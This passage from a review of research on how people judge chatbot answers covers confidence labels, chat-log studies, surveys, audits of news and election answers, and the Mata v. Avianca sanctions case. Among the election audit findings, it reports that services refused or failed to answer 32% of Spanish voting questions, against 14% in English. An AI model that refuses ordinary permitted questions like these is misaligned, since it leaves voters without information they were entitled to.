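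Participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 on average, and incorrect ones at 3.63. If the ratings followed a bell curve, this difference would give an AUROC of about 0.55, which means the ratings predicted which answers were right only slightly better than chance. Steyvers and colleagues found a similar result, although they used different questions and methods.

Confidence labels changed the ratings about as much as correctness did. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, the average rating was 3.77 with high confidence and 3.62 with low confidence. The averages for correct and incorrect answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. A high-confidence label raised the ratings of right and wrong answers by similar amounts, so putting one on a false answer could cancel out any doubts the reader had.

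The kind of indicator mattered less. Text labels and source icons led to slightly more trust than percentages, even though most interviewees had preferred percentages. Many ratings were no different from those of people who saw no indicator.

Once people learned whether the answer was correct, the differences between kinds of indicator disappeared, presumably because people no longer needed a clue to the answer. Trust rose by about 0.5 points on a five-point scale when the answer was right and fell by 1.4 when it was wrong. The level of confidence still mattered, as trust fell further when a wrong answer had come with high confidence. Ulmer and colleagues cite a similar pattern among people, in which confident speakers are persuasive at first but lose credibility when proved wrong, while trust in speakers who hedge is more resilient.

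People trusted the medical answers least. Blanchard and colleagues had noted that none of the experiments they reviewed tested whether people are more careful with some topics than with others, and this result suggests that they are. But among people who saw a confidence indicator, the extra doubt applied to correct and incorrect medical answers alike, so it did not make them better at noticing errors such as a dangerous dose.

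The labels were unrelated to the truth, so this experiment can't show how much a reliable label would help. It does show that people give some weight to a label without knowing whether it is reliable. A provider that adds confidence labels therefore needs to make sure they are accurate.

### Screenshots, quizzes and longer tasks

Warren and colleagues' participants looked at a single exchange for at least 30 seconds. They had nothing to decide and couldn't open the sources or ask a follow-up question. The people advised by Theta and by GPT-4o had to choose an answer, but they also saw fixed replies, and the questions had no bearing on their lives. Bo and colleagues paid a bonus of at most 26 cents for correct answers, which is a much weaker reason to check than a tenant has when a month's rent is at risk.

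Other features of the experiments may have made people more careful than usual. Participants knew that researchers were studying them, and Bo and colleagues required theirs to attempt each question before seeing any advice. Outside experiments, many people ask a chatbot first and never form an opinion of their own.

The choice of models is another limitation. Steyvers and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which are now several generations old, and the prepared answers in the other experiments came mostly from GPT-4o. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones may be harder to notice. People who rarely see errors may also stop looking for them, but experiments in which half of the answers are wrong can't test this.

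Longer tasks are more realistic. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded every click, keystroke and scroll while 77 people used a chatbot based on GPT-4 to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. Participants could ask follow-up questions and use a search engine. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's replies and counted how many ended up in the finished work.

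People whose work contained few of the errors tended to read the task carefully before starting and to edit the text they pasted. Those who relied too much on the chatbot often skipped the instructions, copied whole sections and kept returning to its replies. Some of them hesitated over a false statement and asked the chatbot about it, then accepted it anyway.

These patterns are correlations, so making people read the instructions might not reduce their errors. The researchers also told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits meant to make it necessary. Under that pressure, copying may have been a sensible way to finish, as it can be for someone with a deadline at work.

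## Records of real use: what happens outside the laboratory

Outside experiments, people ask chatbots their own questions, and nobody prompts them to judge the answers. Saved conversations, surveys, audits of public chatbots and court cases give some evidence of what happens in these conditions. These sources are more realistic than laboratory tasks, but they rarely show whether a user noticed a mistake.

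### What users type after an answer

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The pairs come from about 98,000 conversations in two collections. ShareChat contains conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that users had shared publicly, and WildChat contains conversations with ChatGPT whose users had opted in. The latest conversations are from October 2025, so the data doesn't cover the newest models.

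The study gives each user message one of four labels. Suppose the chatbot has just told the tenant that one month's notice is enough under section 12 of the Residential Notice Act.

| The tenant's next message | Label |
|---|---|
| "Where does it say that?" | Checking: asks for evidence or confirmation |
| "My lease says two months." | Challenging: disputes the answer or offers a correction |
| "Please write the letter to my landlord." | Accepting: carries on without visible doubt |
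| "What should I cook tonight?" | Not qualifying: doesn't respond to a claim that can be checked |

About three-quarters of the pairs qualified. Among these, users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers and accepted the rest. A message that both asked for evidence and disputed the answer counted as a challenge.

A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, assigned the labels after reading the answer, the user's message and some of the earlier conversation. One person then reviewed 200 messages labelled "checking" and 200 labelled "challenging", and agreed with 89% and 92% of the labels. If about a tenth of these labels are wrong, the true share of questioned answers could be nearer 26%. Any checks and challenges the model missed would raise that figure, but nobody measured how many there were. Nobody measured whether two people would label the same messages the same way, either.

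Conversations also varied widely around this average. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying answers, users questioned more than 70% of those answers. This group included 14% of conversations seeking technical help, 12% of those seeking information and 5% of those seeking help with writing. Programmers can quickly tell that something is wrong when their code won't run, which may explain part of the difference.

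### Many appeals to authority, few links

The chatbot appealed to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the qualifying answers, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Software found these appeals by searching for set phrases, and a small check suggested that about a third of its matches were wrong. After correction for these errors, appeals to authority still outnumber web addresses by about 16 to 1.

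The count of links is probably too low, because a saved conversation doesn't include everything that was on the screen. Perplexity, a search engine, normally displays its sources separately, and only 0.5% of its saved answers contain a written web address. Its records keep those sources in their own fields, so they allow a fairer test. Among the answers that appeared to cite something, 40% had no source anywhere in the record. Biswas and Lin didn't check whether the remaining sources supported the claims beside them.

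### What a chat log cannot show

Suppose the tenant doubts the answer and checks the statute in another window. If the answer is right, the tenant returns and asks for the letter, and the study labels this "accepting". A tenant who never doubted the answer would get the same label. If the answer is wrong, the tenant may correct the chatbot, which counts as challenging, or close the conversation. In that last case there is no next message, so the study leaves the answer out.

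Blind trust therefore can't explain all of the 71.3% of answers that users accepted. Users also didn't necessarily verify the other 28.7%, because asking "Are you sure?" counts as checking, even though it only produces more text from the same model. The study also didn't establish which answers were correct, so we can't tell appropriate reliance from overreliance.

The two collections may not represent ordinary use either. People who publish a conversation may pick one that impressed or amused them, and people who have agreed to release their chats may avoid private subjects such as health, debt and legal trouble, where a wrong answer could do the most harm.

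### After people notice a hallucination

Surveys can record doubts that don't appear in chat logs. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025. Most questions were open-ended, so people could describe their experience with ChatGPT in their own words.

Of the 187 who used language models, 68% said they had encountered a hallucination, 18% said they hadn't and 14% were unsure. One wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected." People can report only the hallucinations they noticed, so a "no" means only that the person hadn't noticed any.

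About half (49%) said their trust hadn't changed, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen a lot. Some people in the last group had never heard of hallucinations and seem to have lost trust when they saw the survey's example. One began to worry about every answer they had ever received from an AI. The 31% therefore partly measures the effect of learning about hallucinations from researchers.

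Few people gave up on chatbots. Some went back to ordinary web searches for facts, while others used ChatGPT as much as before but more warily. A quarter said they checked answers according to what was at stake. One said they were more likely to check an answer if a mistake would have serious consequences, if they knew little about the subject or if the answer seemed illogical. The first two rules are sensible, but the third wouldn't help the tenant, whose false answer came with logical reasoning.

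Ryser and colleagues recommend using intuition to detect hallucinations when people can't verify an answer, though they warn that it can create false confidence. Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues and by Warren and colleagues give little support for this advice, because answers that felt right were only slightly more likely to be correct.

In Ryser and colleagues' German and Swiss survey, 38% said they always verified what a chatbot told them, compared with 1.4% of the 1,000 Americans in Warren and colleagues' survey. Differences in question wording and recruitment may explain some of this gap. Ryser and colleagues recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and e-mail, and a quarter were students. Some of those who claimed to verify everything also described relying on ChatGPT's summaries without checking them.

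### Where records and experiments disagree

In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, trust fell sharply when people learned that an answer was wrong. But in a survey by Ryser and colleagues, half of the respondents reported no change in trust after months or years of use. These results can both be true because the experiment showed each person only one answer, so people who saw a wrong one had nothing else to judge the chatbot by. Regular users can weigh an invented fact against many useful replies, and some had been sceptical from the start.

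The findings on links conflict more directly. In experiments, people rated answers with sources as more trustworthy, often without opening the sources. In the chat logs, the ratio of challenged to accepted answers was almost twice as high when the answer contained a web address, after adjusting for subject, platform, answer length and position in the conversation. Chatbots may supply links mainly when the subject is disputed or the user has already asked for evidence, so this difference doesn't show that links make people suspicious. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning links at random.

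Hedging was weakly associated with how users replied. When answers expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checked to accepted answers was 10% higher, and the ratio of challenged to accepted answers was 4% higher. Wording affected reliance far more in the trivia experiment on hedging phrases. The software that searched the logs grouped many kinds of hedge together, including routine caveats, which would weaken the association. The logs also don't show when a user responds to a hedge by looking elsewhere, as the trivia players could.

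In both experiments and logs, many people take their doubts back to the chatbot. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' participants did so when the researchers suggested it, and almost always kept their original answer. In the logs, people do it on their own, but nobody has checked whether the second reply was better than the first.

### Audits of news and viral images

Auditors ask public chatbots questions that ordinary users might ask, and people who know the subject grade the replies. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers scored the replies for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

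Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods about the most sensitive subjects. But some presented old policies or figures as current, and several stated a rule for one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. The tenant would face the same risk in a country where housing law varies by region.

Answers could also change from one day to the next, as the title of Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* suggests. Random sampling, new search results or an update to the model can cause this. Someone who asks only once can't tell whether they got one of the correct answers.

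In a separate trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims from social media shortly before publishing its own articles on the claims, and again afterwards. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model described a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real. Full Fact lists this as one error, although three models made it, and doesn't give the total number of questions, so an error rate can't be calculated from the 39.

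Publishing a correction helped, but not always. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right after Full Fact's article appeared. In five other cases, at least one model repeated its mistake. Grok corrected a quotation falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then wrongly stated that he wasn't the mayor.

OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used their developer interfaces, which differ from the products most people use. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them. This is a fair objection to using the trial to measure the consumer products. But Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online for Gemini to find. People who ask about a viral picture on its first day can't count on that.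 X, which offers Grok, didn't reply.

Broadcasters have run larger tests on news. In December 2024, 45 BBC journalists graded answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to 100 questions about current events. According to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*, the journalists judged each answer on seven criteria, including accuracy, attribution to sources, impartiality and context, and rated it from "no issues" to "significant issues". They found problems in 51% of the answers. A larger European study followed in October 2025, and Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports its results for the same four assistants.

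| Assistant | Answers with a significant issue | Answers with a sourcing fault |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Most of Gemini's failures seem to have been missing or wrong attributions. An answer can be accurate without naming a source, so the 76% figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of its answers were false. Other answers were misleading about the facts. Perplexity, for example, described surrogacy as illegal in the Czech Republic, where the law doesn't regulate it. These assistants have since received newer models, so the ranking is probably out of date.

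### Voting information before the 2026 midterms

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) surveyed 2,499 British adults around the 2024 general election. Among chatbot users, 32% said they had used one to find information relevant to their vote, equivalent to about 13% of eligible voters.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* reports that researchers asked the services questions copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races. In a sample from that month, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong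 day or skip a required step.

Accuracy depended more on the service than on the question. On voting questions, about one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones. A voter who believed them could have lost the chance to register. The services also refused or failed to answer 32% of the Spanish voting questions, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

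Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on Claude's website, which considerably weakens the objection. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

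Two other audits asked chatbots about elections in 2026. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, covers 2,400 prompts and responses from six models, with the prompts written for ten states. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about elections and other news. The headline rates range from 14% to 90%, largely because the auditors counted different things.

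| Audit | Narrower count | Broader count |
|---|---|---|
| Gardner, how to vote | 5.9% could mislead a voter | 13.9% had a wrong or outdated fact |
| ISD, general questions in English | 12% were inaccurate or outdated | 29% when incomplete or unclear answers also count |
| Bloomberg Government, on Forum AI's election questions | Nearly 36% had a factual error | 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources |

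The first two audits found similar rates of wrong or outdated facts, at 13.9% and 12%. Forum AI also tested opinions and political news, so its higher rate may reflect harder questions. The broader counts may still be fair, because an answer can be harmful without containing a false statement. For example, an answer that lists some accepted forms of identification but omits the one a voter owns could lead that person not to vote.

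These rates are much higher than the best models' error rates on easy questions, and lower than some of those models' hallucination rates on obscure ones. But an audit can't measure how many voters were misled. The mix of questions in Gardner reflects what the researchers chose to ask, and nobody knows how many people asked each service each question, or how many of them then looked at an official website.

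### How an invented case reached a judge

Court records can show what happened after someone believed a false answer. Sarkar's example of lawyers who trusted ChatGPT comes from *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline in a federal court in New York. The judge's sanctions order of June 2023 describes how the people who should have caught the invented precedents missed them.

1. Steven Schwartz, the passenger's lawyer, used ChatGPT for research and put its cases into a brief without reading them in a legal database.
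2. Peter LoDuca signed the brief, because Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court. He didn't read the cases either.
3. The airline's lawyers searched for the cases and told the court that they couldn't find several of them. The judge couldn't find them either and ordered LoDuca, as the lawyer who had signed the brief, to produce copies.
4. Schwartz and LoDuca had another chance to withdraw the brief. Instead, they submitted text that ChatGPT had generated as if it came from the court opinions.

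The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. In Biswas and Lin's scheme, Schwartz's asking ChatGPT whether a case was real would count as checking. LoDuca trusted a colleague he had known for years, so having a second reader added no protection. The error was found only when the brief reached people who had a reason to want it to fail and who looked for the cases outside ChatGPT.

Unlike most users, the tenant has an opponent who will read the chatbot's answer. When the landlord sees the letter, he or she may well object that the Residential Notice Act doesn't exist, but a landlord who wants the tenant to leave early might say nothing.

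Courts have since dealt with many similar filings, and a count of them is evidence that the harm continues in a profession with strict rules and good databases, but it can't give a rate. Suppose judges identify 500 filings with invented citations in a year. The true number is 1,000 if they catch half and 10,000 if they catch one in twenty. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many filings lawyers prepared with a chatbot's help. The count could double because lawyers became more careless, because more of them used chatbots, or because judges started to look up every citation.
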